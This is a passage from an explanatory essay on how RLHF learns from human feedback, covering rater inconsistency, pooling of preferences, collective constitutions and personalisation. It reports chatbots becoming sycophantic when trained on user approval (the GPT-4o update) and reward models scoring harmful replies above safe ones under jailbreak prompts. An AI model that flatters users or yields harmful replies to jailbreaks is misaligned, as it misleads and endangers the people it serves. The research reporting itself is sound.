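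Votes depend partly on how many people see an answer, and a memorable answer can be wrong, so it would be a mistake to conclude from them that chatbots should reason less and appeal more to emotion. When Zhang and colleagues showed people a real answer next to an ordinary AI-written one and asked which they would like or endorse, people chose the AI-written answer 60% of the time. Votes and side-by-side choices can therefore disagree, even though both measure what people like.

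A product records what someone chose given what they knew and felt at that moment. The person with the failed booking didn't know it had failed when they gave the thumbs up, and would take it back at the airport. Showing them the error message would solve that problem. The nervous speaker might know all the relevant facts and still choose to be soothed tonight, then wish tomorrow that the chatbot had been firmer.

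A user's later reaction doesn't automatically deserve more weight than their first one, either. If a projector fails and a talk goes badly, the speaker may unfairly blame a chatbot's good advice. A chatbot could also earn later approval by changing what people approve of, which raises further problems for value learning theory.

### Possible remedies

A product could ask for a second rating after the talk, when the speaker knows how it went. This should help most when users later learn a fact they lacked at first, as with the failed booking. But some people won't answer, and those who do may have talked to the chatbot many times since, so it's harder to tell which reply affected the outcome. Counting the code that programmers keep is also a delayed signal, but it works because the software can trace each edit, which it can't do for the effects of comforting advice.

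Continued use is easier to measure than benefit, but it's a poor substitute because people also return to things they wish they used less. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave them more often on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. They also warn that long-term signals such as continued use can be much harder to model than hearts.

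A developer could also measure satisfaction and benefit separately, by asking the user whether the reply was pleasant and, later, whether it helped. Meta took a step in this direction by using separate rewards for hearts, helpfulness and safety, which let its researchers see that hearts and safety tended to conflict.

Some evidence supports limiting the weight of user feedback. Meta's chatbot lost only a little helpfulness when hearts had a weight of 0.1, against 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, but lost more when hearts had a weight of 0.3. However, its safety score fell by a similar amount at both weights, so even a small weight isn't necessarily safe. Han and colleagues had also tried to remove examples that rewarded unsafe replies, with little success.

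A tool can also use behaviour to decide when to ask. The chatbot in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019) estimated how satisfied its partner was, carried on if the estimate was high enough and otherwise asked for feedback. This takes less of people's time than constant questions, but it would not question the users in the GPT-4o episode who were happy to be flattered. A developer worried about sycophancy would also need to question some satisfied users, preferably after they had acted on the advice.

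## Do the answers reflect preferences that people hold?

A rater who must choose between two replies to the nervous speaker will choose one, even if they have no view on how a chatbot should treat frightened people. Training treats that choice like any other. Survey researchers and psychologists have known for decades that people readily answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that the wording of a question can create the opinion it seems to record. If this happens often in preference data, reward models are learning partly from answers that don't reflect preferences the raters hold.

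### Answers without opinions

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers the same people gave to the same policy questions at different times. On many issues, a person's first answer barely predicted the later one. For example, when asked whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, many people seemed to answer more or less at random each time. Converse called such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey results can change greatly when researchers add a "don't know" option.

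The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described preference reversals in 1971. Given one gamble that almost always pays $4 and another that pays $16 about a third of the time, many people choose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. The reversals mostly go in this direction, so people aren't answering at random. They seem to pay more attention to the odds when choosing and to the money when pricing.

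Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference while answering instead of looking up one they already had. In a standard example, people react differently to the same treatment depending on whether they are told its survival rate is 90% or its mortality rate is 10%. The political scientist John Zaller's 1992 explanation is that people hold many conflicting considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind. A rater may pick the warm reply today because they remember their own stage fright, then pick the blunt one tomorrow when that memory doesn't come to mind.

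Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, argue that developers should look for answers that don't reflect existing preferences before deciding how to combine different people's preferences. If someone has no attitude on a question, there is no preference to combine. A preference that someone forms while answering does contain some information about them, but the developer has to decide which wording of the question to trust.

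### Looking for people who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public data sets for unstable answers. One, PRISM, contains people's scores for chatbot replies, from 1 to 100. The other comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

Ghafouri and colleagues call a pair of items inconsistent if the two have nearly the same meaning but one person scored them at least 15 points apart. Software measured how similar two prompts were, on a scale where 1 means identical. The cut-off for counting as similar was 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody scored the same prompt twice. In PRISM, 136 of the similar pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, and 27% of the people had at least one inconsistent pair. In PluriHarms, 91 of the 100 people did.

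Both rates are hard to interpret. In 70 of the 136 PRISM pairs, the prompts were identical but the replies were not, so the different scores may have been reasonable. The rate was 55% in a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, reported in an appendix, but that figure probably has the same flaw. In PluriHarms, only seven pairs of prompts passed the cut-off, and the researchers think four of those deserve different scores. In one of the four, one prompt asks how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and the other asks about 14- to 16-year-olds.

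The stricter test in PRISM kept only cases where the same person had twice scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. This left 44 pairs of scores, which differed by 35 points on average. The team sorted the pairs by hand.

| Category | Pairs | Example | One person's scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | 25 | An ordinary greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
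| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact (a misread task or a careless click) | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's message | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

It's hard to imagine a single opinion about "Hi there! How can I help you today?" that would justify all three scores. The answer about Kanye West could be seen as balanced or evasive, and the rater may have seen it differently each time.

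The greeting also shows how small this sample is, since three scores for one reply make up three of the 44 pairs. Only four pairs concerned ethics or politics, where unstable answers would matter most. Sorting the pairs also took judgement, and the coders identified non-attitudes partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. The team's finding that all 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were non-attitudes is therefore close to true by definition. Because the team examined only pairs at least 15 points apart, the 44 cases can't show how often people contradict themselves when they score an identical reply twice.

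PluriHarms includes seven pairs of requests, three of which the researchers consider equivalent, so it can be used to test whether wording changes people's scores. In 71% of cases, people scored the two versions within 15 points of each other, but in 17% the gap was more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

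That looks like a reaction to the wording rather than the danger. Other gaps are easier to defend. For example, one version of a question about finding weaknesses in an app specifies "without exploiting them", while the supposedly equivalent version leaves this out and asks for detailed steps. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. The raters had all passed attention checks, so carelessness is a less likely explanation, though someone can pass those checks and still skim later prompts.

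### Do inconsistent raters change the verdict?

The most alarming figure in the paper is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. It uses a different measure of inconsistency. Language models first sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each person and theme, the researchers then calculated

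inconsistency = spread of the person's scores within the theme / spread expected in random groups of that person's scores

where the spread is the statistical variance. A ratio near 1 means that the person's scores for prompts on one theme vary as much as their scores for prompts picked at random. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters, counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50, and compared panels drawn from everyone with panels drawn from the more consistent half. The more consistent half scored prompts 13 points higher on average than the other half, so more prompts crossed the line.

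PluriHarms deliberately contains both mild and severe prompts. Suppose someone gives 20 to a question about how schools record grades and 90 to a request for a particular child's personal details. They are distinguishing between the two prompts, but the gap raises their measured inconsistency on privacy, while someone who gives every privacy prompt 80 looks very reliable. Removing the "inconsistent" raters may therefore remove some of the people who read most closely and keep those who react only to the topic.

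The 18.6% figure is also uncertain. An appendix reports 17 flipped prompts, which would be 11.3% of the 150, and the paper doesn't say how many prompts the 18.6% is based on. Verdicts also flip unusually easily in this data set because its creators chose mostly borderline prompts. The simulation does show that a five-person panel's verdict can depend on who sits on it. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a reward model on filtered answers, and they call it an open question whether filtering would help.

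PluriHarms instead interprets the same variation as a sign that people hold different values. In its analysis, features of the prompts explained about 27% of the variation in scores. Raters' backgrounds and psychological traits explained only 2%, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. For instance, people who had experienced more abuse online tended to see more harm. The unexplained variation could reflect unmeasured values or noise.

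Their results show that people weren't all answering at random, because safety models predicted people's scores significantly better when the researchers adapted them to the individual rater. Part of that gain might come from learning that some people score everything high, though. Researchers would have to show the same people the same prompts again to tell how much of the variation comes from people disagreeing and how much from individuals answering inconsistently.

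### Do the errors cancel out?

Developers might reasonably reply that not every answer needs to be meaningful. Suppose 70% of raters have a view on the two replies to the nervous speaker, and 60% of those prefer the blunt one. The other 30% click at random. Raters then choose the blunt reply 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50% = 57% of the time. The random clicks shrink its lead but don't change the winner, and with enough raters, developers can measure the lead as precisely as they need. If nobody has a view, as with two greetings, the choices split evenly and the reward model learns nothing, which wastes money but does little other harm.

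Some of Ghafouri and colleagues' own data fit this argument. About 22% of people changed their score by more than 30 points between the two versions of the question about the app, but the average score rose only from 48.2 to 49.3.

In a larger study, *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people were asked which position they preferred for an ad: before, early in, late in or after a chatbot's reply. They compared these positions for 258 conversations. The researchers split the conversations into random halves and estimated from each half how much people favoured each position. The two sets of estimates agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.975 for ads labelled as sponsored and 0.966 for unlabelled ones, out of a maximum of 1. Individual answers were far less predictable. A model trained on people's answers to this and five related questions, such as which ad was easier to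 notice, correctly predicted only 51% of new answers for labelled ads and 56% for unlabelled ones, with three possible answers to each question.

So averages can be very stable even when single answers are not. But this reliability only shows that another batch of similar answers would give the same result, and that result can still misrepresent what people prefer. If the 30% of raters without a view picked the longer reply instead of clicking at random, and the longer reply happened to be the warm one, the blunt reply would win only 0.7 × 60% = 42% of the choices. The warm reply would win with 58%, although most people with a view prefer the blunt one. Asking ten thousand more raters would only measure the 58% more precisely, and any two random halves of them would give nearly the same result.

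Raters may use length as a cue for quality because long replies look thorough. Bullet points and bold headings can also make a reply look organised whether or not the advice is good, and a confident or sympathetic first sentence may colour how people read the rest. When many raters share such a habit, their errors all point in the same direction. The reward model learns to give the cue a higher score, and the policy learns to produce more of it. The reactor prompts may be an example of a shared reaction to wording, because the average score fell from 80 for one version to 65 for the other, a gap that more raters wouldn't have closed.

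People's reactions to presentation can be reasonable rather than biased. Bullet points help people follow instructions, and a sympathetic first sentence may be the most useful part of the reply for the nervous speaker. In the advertising study, people preferred an unlabelled ad late in the reply but a labelled ad after it. This makes sense because the label told them what they were reading. A developer who had tested only unlabelled ads would have had a highly reproducible result that was wrong for labelled ones.

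One way to distinguish a bias toward length from a real benefit is to ask people to choose between the same advice with and without padding, then tell them how the versions differed and ask whether they want a chatbot to pad its advice. Someone who chose the padded version but says they don't want padding was probably using length as a shortcut for judging quality.

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that tests of chatbots trained with RLHF may share the faults of the training data. They take seriously the objection that the chatbots' popularity might suggest the data are good enough, but if raters who are impressed by length also judge the finished model, a long-winded model will score well. Bansal and colleagues found the same problem with feedback formats.

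### What each check can detect

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show the same item again later | Random clicking and non-attitudes | Habits that stay the same, such as always picking the longer reply |
| Reword the item or the question | Preferences that depend on the wording | Preferences that depend on something else, such as mood |
| Swap the order of the replies | A habit of picking whichever comes first | Anything unrelated to position |
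| Change only the length, format or opening | A shared reaction to that feature | Features that nobody thought of changing |
| Interview raters about their reasons | Different readings of the instructions | Influences that raters don't notice |

Repeating items to check whether people answer consistently costs little. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't answer from memory. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a budget of $5,000. Someone who clicks at random will match their earlier two-way choices about half the time, so 20 repeats are usually enough to detect random clicking. They aren't enough to rank careful raters, because a consistency of 80% measured on 20 items has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

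The most thorough check repeats 20–30% of the items a week or two later, tests different wordings and adds interviews with 10 to 20 raters. This roughly doubles the cost of annotation. The delay also helps catch temporary shifts in people's answers, such as those that followed conversations with chatbots.

A changed answer may be better informed than the original. A person who marked a robot down for knocking over a can, then raised the rating after seeing it pick the can up, would fail a consistency check despite knowing more the second time. Developers who automatically discard changed answers would therefore lose some of the better-informed ones.

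Software can easily randomise which reply comes first, so that a preference for one position cancels out in the average. Replacing people with a language model doesn't avoid the problem. Ai and colleagues asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to judge the same pairs in both orders. On average, the models changed their verdict in 31% of cases, and even the most consistent model did so in 24%.

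None of the consistency checks can detect when raters understand the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive and always choose the warm reply, while another may take it to mean practical and always choose the blunt one. Both will pass every repeat, rewording and swap. They may agree that a frightened person needs comfort first and advice second, and disagree only about which of these the word "helpful" covers.

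The stored comparisons look the same either way, but the developer should respond differently. If the raters hold different values, the developer has to find a way to represent both. If they only read the word differently, the developer should rewrite the instructions, for instance by asking about emotional support and practical advice separately. Agreement rates alone don't show how much of the disagreement comes from each cause.

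Interviews are the most direct way to find out whether answers reflect preferences that people hold. A statistical method called differential item functioning compares groups whose answers mostly match and looks for items on which they differ. It needs many answers per person and information about who the raters are, which preference data sets often lack. Definitions are of limited help, because a definition such as "assists the user" still leaves people to decide what counts as assistance.

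### Answering as someone who trains an AI

People with a clear preference may also answer differently because they know how their answer will be used. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. In the first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 offers to split $10, half from other people and half from an AI. About half of the participants were told beforehand that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session.

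Those people rejected more offers of $3 or less than the control group did, but the groups did not differ on larger offers. In a second experiment, people did the same when only others would ever face the AI. They gave up money to make the AI fairer, but only a little. Each person received 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 could cost at most 15 cents.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the effect again in all five of its experiments. People who had trained the AI also kept rejecting unfair offers more often in a later session, after the researchers told them that their answers would no longer be used.

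It's less clear what people were trying to do. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2024), Kool says people may not have been thinking about future consequences. Later experiments support him. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), Treiman, Ho and Kool had people train an AI to respond to offers that they or others would make later. Accepting low offers would have earned people more right away and taught the AI to accept low offers in future. They still rejected unfair offers, which looks more like a gut reaction than a plan.

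Some of the difference in the 2023 experiments could simply come from feeling watched. The people training the AI saw a picture of a webcam with every offer, to remind them that it was learning from them, and the control group did not. Splitting a few dollars is also very different from comparing chatbot replies, so the size of the effect doesn't transfer to that task.

If raters do behave this way, their answers aren't necessarily false. Someone might enjoy the warm reply more but vote for the blunt one because they think chatbots shouldn't coddle people. The developer then has to know which judgement the data contain. A rater who sees only "Which is better?" has to guess whether the developer means "Which reply would you rather get?" or "Which reply should a chatbot give?" People also don't always teach an AI to be nicer than they are. In 2016, Twitter users trained Microsoft's chatbot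 Tay to post racist and antisemitic messages in less than a day.

### A survey or a rulebook?

Survey researchers would normally settle such questions before collecting any answers. D'Alonzo and colleagues find that RLHF falls short of survey research standards in four areas. The first is construct validity, which is whether a question measures what it is supposed to. The different readings of "helpful" put this in doubt. Researchers also have to define the population the answers are meant to represent, justify how they combine the answers, and limit their conclusions to what the answers support. For example, a survey of 40 contractors can be useful, but researchers should not report its results as the values of humanity.

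But D'Alonzo and colleagues describe RLHF as a hybrid of survey research and content moderation, because it also determines which outputs a model may produce. The raters for Safe RLHF-V who had to give most refusals a zero for helpfulness were applying a rule, as content moderators do, rather than reporting what they liked. For such work, it doesn't matter whether raters hold the preference, and the developer should check whether they applied the rule correctly.

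For much preference data, raters get pages of instructions and use their own taste where the instructions don't settle a choice. The stored comparison doesn't show whether the instructions or the rater's taste decided it. A developer could ask raters to mark the choices that the instructions settled. If raters disagree on one of those, somebody misapplied a rule or the rule is unclear. For the remaining choices, the developer can repeat and reword the questions to find out whether the answers reflect a stable preference.

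## Whose answers count, and in what role?

Suppose raters disagree about the two replies to the nervous speaker, and repeated questions show that they all mean what they say. The developer could side with the majority, try to serve both groups, or overrule everyone. The right response depends on why the developer asked the raters.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters: extension, evidence, and authority. In the extension role, raters answer as the designers would if the designers had time to look at every case. In the evidence role, their answers help the developer learn a fact or find out what a community thinks. In the authority role, raters decide on behalf of the people they represent, and the developer has a reason to comply even when it thinks the raters are wrong.

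| Role | Example | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check answers | How to combine them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extension | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | People who judge as the designers do | Which reply best fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' answers | Majority, treating dissent as noise |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | See whether raters agree | Usually majority |
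| Evidence about a community | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | Don't expect agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Don't expect agreement, with each other or with the designers | A rule that people can accept as fair |

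The election example is debatable. Whether a chatbot says who won is a policy choice, but a panel that voted for silence would be withholding a fact from users.

Existing projects mix the roles. OpenAI's researchers wrote that InstructGPT was aligned to their own preferences, and they screened contractors partly by how often the contractors agreed with them. This is extension, which makes sense as long as nobody describes the result as the public's view. Anthropic's 2022 project let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" for themselves, which Coyne classes as evidence, but the researchers also discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel, so the evidence was not fully independent. Coyne worries most about developers who claim to give raters one role but actually give them another. For example, a company that removes the raters who disagree with it and then says "our raters decided" shifts the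 blame for bad outputs without giving up any control.

### What pooling does

Most reward models combine everyone's comparisons without recording who made them. Suppose 60 of 100 people mildly prefer a blunt reply, A, to a warm one, B, and value A at 1 and B at 0. The other 40 badly need sympathy, and value A at 0 and B at 3. The average value is 0.6 for A and 1.2 for B. But if everyone always picks the reply they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With the drift penalty τ at 0.1, a chatbot that used to write both replies equally often will write A about 58 times as often as B after training on these scores.

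More comparisons won't fix this. If the forty valued B at 0.5 instead of 3, they would make the same choices, but A would have the higher average, 0.6 against 0.2. No algorithm can distinguish these two cases using only the choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove more generally that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always rank options by average value, even with unlimited data.

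Mistakes can help comparisons reflect how much people care. If people chose with the randomness that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the sixty would pick A 73% of the time, the forty would pick B 95% of the time, and B would win 54% of all comparisons. This result requires everyone's error rate to fall in the same way as they care more, which is not a safe assumption.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects raters' answers but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they had. They prove that when there is hidden context, the standard method ranks replies by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. A reply's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all its rivals. (The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair comes up equally often.)

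With two replies, this is majority rule, but with three it may not be. Suppose a third reply, C, offers sympathy and no advice. The sixty rank the replies A, B, C, and the forty rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (blunt) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (warm) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (sympathy only) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

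B now comes first because of the developer's choice of which replies to show, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Raters can also manipulate the result. If the sixty pretend to prefer C to B, B's average drops to 40% and A wins again. Paid crowdworkers have little reason to do this, but people taking part in a public exercise about abortion or elections might.

In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These high-income customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The change slightly improves the answers for most users but badly hurts the few who can't afford college without the grant.

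### Showing the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign to the developer that something hidden is affecting the raters' answers. To test this, they trained reward models on Anthropic's data, in which raters had judged half of the pairs of replies for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The models were trained on both halves together, without labels showing which half each pair came from. Then they used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful replies, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one.

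| Training data and method | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful reply to harmless prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of the predicted range | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, bottom 1% of the predicted range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each reply by the bottom of its predicted range, which penalises replies that are good by one standard and terrible by another. Predicting the range did not help by itself. The rule makes sense when one serious objection should be enough to reject a reply, but for matters of taste it would favour bland replies that nobody minds. The developer still can't learn from this method how much the forty care about sympathy, because it is trained on the same kind of comparisons.

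The table is also a partial test of Coyne's main recommendation to split annotation into separate qualities and choose the right role for each. Pooling the qualities clearly lost something, since the model trained only on harmlessness hardly ever fell for a jailbreak. But that model was no better than chance at recognising a helpful reply, so somebody still has to combine the two scores. Coyne leaves open how much each should count, but points out that a single overall score also contains such weights.

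### What written principles leave to raters

Written principles could settle the weights in advance if they didn't conflict. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how often they do, using pairs of replies from two public data sets, Anthropic's harmlessness data and PKU-SafeRLHF. For each pair, GPT-4o judged which reply better fitted each of 21 principles, such as being helpful, rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech, or whether the principle favoured neither.

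In 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different replies, so the human rater had to decide which mattered more. In Anthropic's data, raters tended to side with the principles opposing conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and against those about helpfulness, obedience and free speech. This is roughly what one would expect from people told to look for harm.

More surprisingly, when at least one principle favoured a reply and none favoured the alternative, human raters still picked the alternative in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data. In the other set they did so in 14–20% of cases, depending on whether they were judging helpfulness, safety or overall quality. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary.

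I think that's too strong because of how they define a consensus. A single principle can form a "consensus" if the other 20 don't apply, and a rater may have cared about something that isn't on the list. GPT-4o may also have misjudged which reply fitted the principle. A rater who departs from the consensus makes a mistake only if their role was to apply those principles for the designers.

Splitting the labels didn't remove this problem. Raters who judged only helpfulness went against the consensus more often than those who judged overall quality (20.0% versus 14.4%), presumably because many of the principles are about harm.

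Training also did not reliably pass on the raters' priorities. The team's own reward models ranked the principles much as the raters had, but the chatbots trained with those reward models did not, and their rankings were no closer to the raters' than before that training. The researchers measured the chatbots' rankings by asking them to choose between replies, so the replies the chatbots write might follow the raters' priorities more closely.

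### Asking the public for rules

If raters can't avoid making value judgements, a developer might at least ask a wider public which values to use. Three projects have tried this on a fairly large scale.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The participants cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and rules a chatbot couldn't follow, which left 275 proposals. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, then scored each proposal by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement.

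If 95% of one group and 60% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.57, the product of the two. The cut-off was 0.723, so the statement would fail even if the first group were twice the size of the second, which would bring overall agreement to 83%. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the scores protects a minority only if it is large and distinct enough to form its own group. If a minority is instead spread thinly, so that a tenth of each group rejects a rule, the rule scores 0.81 and gets in, even if that tenth are the people it affects most.

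About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution also appeared in the one Anthropic was using. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The team then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories, including disability, of a standard test, and scored about the same in mathematics and general knowledge. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it wasn't, while the other model refused to answer.

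On political opinion questions, however, the public's model matched the answers of every US political group slightly less well than the other model did, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. This isn't necessarily a failure, because people may well want a chatbot to be more neutral than they are. So representing people's rules for a chatbot is a different goal from representing their opinions.

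The constitution had no rule for which principle takes priority when two conflict, so the model had to resolve such conflicts during training. According to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows individual principles in its constitution.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, wanted guidance more specific than rules like "be fun". They offered 500 Americans a choice of three deliberately divisive chatbot requests: a Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old behave, and someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what to pay attention to in order to answer well, then condensed the interview into a "values card". One card might be about helping the girl find older people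 she trusts, and another about helping her decide without pressure.

Participants then read short stories about someone who moves from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. If most said yes, the software drew an arrow between the two values. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm that gives more weight to arrows from values that themselves rank highly. On abortion, the value most common among women who had considered having one rose towards the top as more people took part, though nobody had named these women as experts. A plain vote count didn't produce the same rise, but this is only one value in one scenario.

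In the study, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process. After seeing their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise, 89% thought its place was fair. But the language model that ran the interviews also wrote the stories, with instructions to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so people may have been agreeing with a well-told story. One check would be to write an equally persuasive story for the opposite change and see whether people accept that too. The study also stopped before training a model, so participants approved of a diagram without knowing how a chatbot based on it would behave.

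OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares people's preferences with the company's rulebook, the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four replies to each prompt and explaining their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched people's about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

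Researchers and language models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. It adopted some, postponed others and set some aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not ask the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence and OpenAI kept the authority. That's a legitimate way to run a consultation, and the company was open about the review, but it falls well short of letting the public decide.

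### Giving people different models

Another option is to give different people different replies. If a chatbot could give the blunt reply to the sixty and the warm reply to the forty, the average value would be 1.8, compared with 1.2 for giving everyone the warm reply.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people prefer a model trained on their own preferences. They went back to 530 people in 52 countries who had scored chatbot replies for the PRISM data set two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of Llama side by side without knowing which was which. One was the ordinary model. Another was trained with DPO on everyone's pooled PRISM scores. A third, the personalised version, had similar training but also learned a short code for each person, which the software put in front of that person's messages. The last had no extra training but received a written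 description of the user.

| Version | Favourite first reply | Rating compared with the ordinary model, on a 100-point scale | What people would pay per week, compared with the ordinary model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – | – |
| Written description | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Personalised training beat pooled training by about 1.5 points, but the difference was not statistically significant when people ranked the models after a full conversation. Most of the benefit came from training on a varied group's preferences rather than from personalising that training, partly because both trained versions wrote longer replies. Every additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that people would choose a first reply by about 1.6. The written descriptions did badly largely because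 they led to shorter replies. The models were small, so these results are weak evidence about personalisation in the leading chatbots.

It's unclear why the personal codes added so little. People may want much the same things from a chatbot, or the codes may have missed much of how people differ. The pooled model had also trained on these participants' scores, so if they brought up the same topics as before, it may already have learned what they liked.

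Both kinds of training also made the model more sycophantic and more likely to act like a friend, and people rated replies with these traits more highly. A personalised model trained on approval can therefore become sycophantic, as the GPT-4o update did, but in a way tailored to one person. Participants were much happier for a system to learn from their ratings and stated wishes than from their demographics or chat history. Replacing the participants with simulated users would not have worked well. When GPT-4o played each participant and held the conversations itself, it picked that person's favourite model 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

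### What personalisation can't settle

Personalisation works best when the user is the only one affected. Suppose the nervous speaker feels better and asks for a few lines that make a colleague look incompetent. A perfectly personalised chatbot could predict what sort of joke the speaker enjoys, but the colleague has never rated anything, and no amount of data about the speaker will represent the colleague's preferences.

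The harm can also come from many users at once. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of a model that faithfully helps its user win votes for a political party. If competing campaigners all used such models, their campaigns could become so persuasive that they damage everyone's ability to think about politics. Each campaigner would get what they asked for, and giving each one a separate model would make the problem worse.

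Most elicitation tools would miss this because they show the rater one conversation at a time. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants judged individual prompts without necessarily considering wider effects such as targeted political persuasion, and cites this as a reason for caution about the changes they favoured. A tool could instead describe what happens if a million people make the same request, and ask the people affected. Raters would then be judging a policy, which takes more time and knowledge than choosing a reply.

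A developer also has to choose a default for new users, about whom it knows nothing. Kirk and colleagues' method gives them a generic code learned from everybody, which brings back the pooling problem. Somebody also has to decide which behaviour users may adjust. The speaker can reasonably choose between warmth and bluntness, but the limit on what a chatbot will write about the colleague has to hold for every user, including those who oppose it.

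## What would be missing even if every tool worked?

Suppose a developer has decided whose answers count, and these people will answer any number of questions carefully and consistently. The developer can also observe everything they do. This would remove the practical difficulties, but the developer still couldn't determine people's values from the results alone.

### One smoker, many explanations

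Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine a machine that already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. It has nothing to gain from watching or asking, because it can predict every action and every answer. To find out what the person values, it has to split this behaviour into two parts. One is a reward function, which describes what the person wants. The other is a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. A split fits if

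planner(reward function) = behaviour

Suppose a smoker buys a packet every morning and says every evening that they want to quit. Very different accounts of which parts of this behaviour reflect their preferences and which are mistakes fit it equally well.

| What the smoker wants | How the smoker pursues it |
| --- | --- |
| Cigarettes | Competently, and the talk of quitting is to please other people |
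| A life without cigarettes | Badly, because of an addiction |
| Nothing | By a fixed routine that ignores wants |
| To do exactly what they do at each moment | Perfectly |
| To avoid doing exactly that | By always choosing the worst option |

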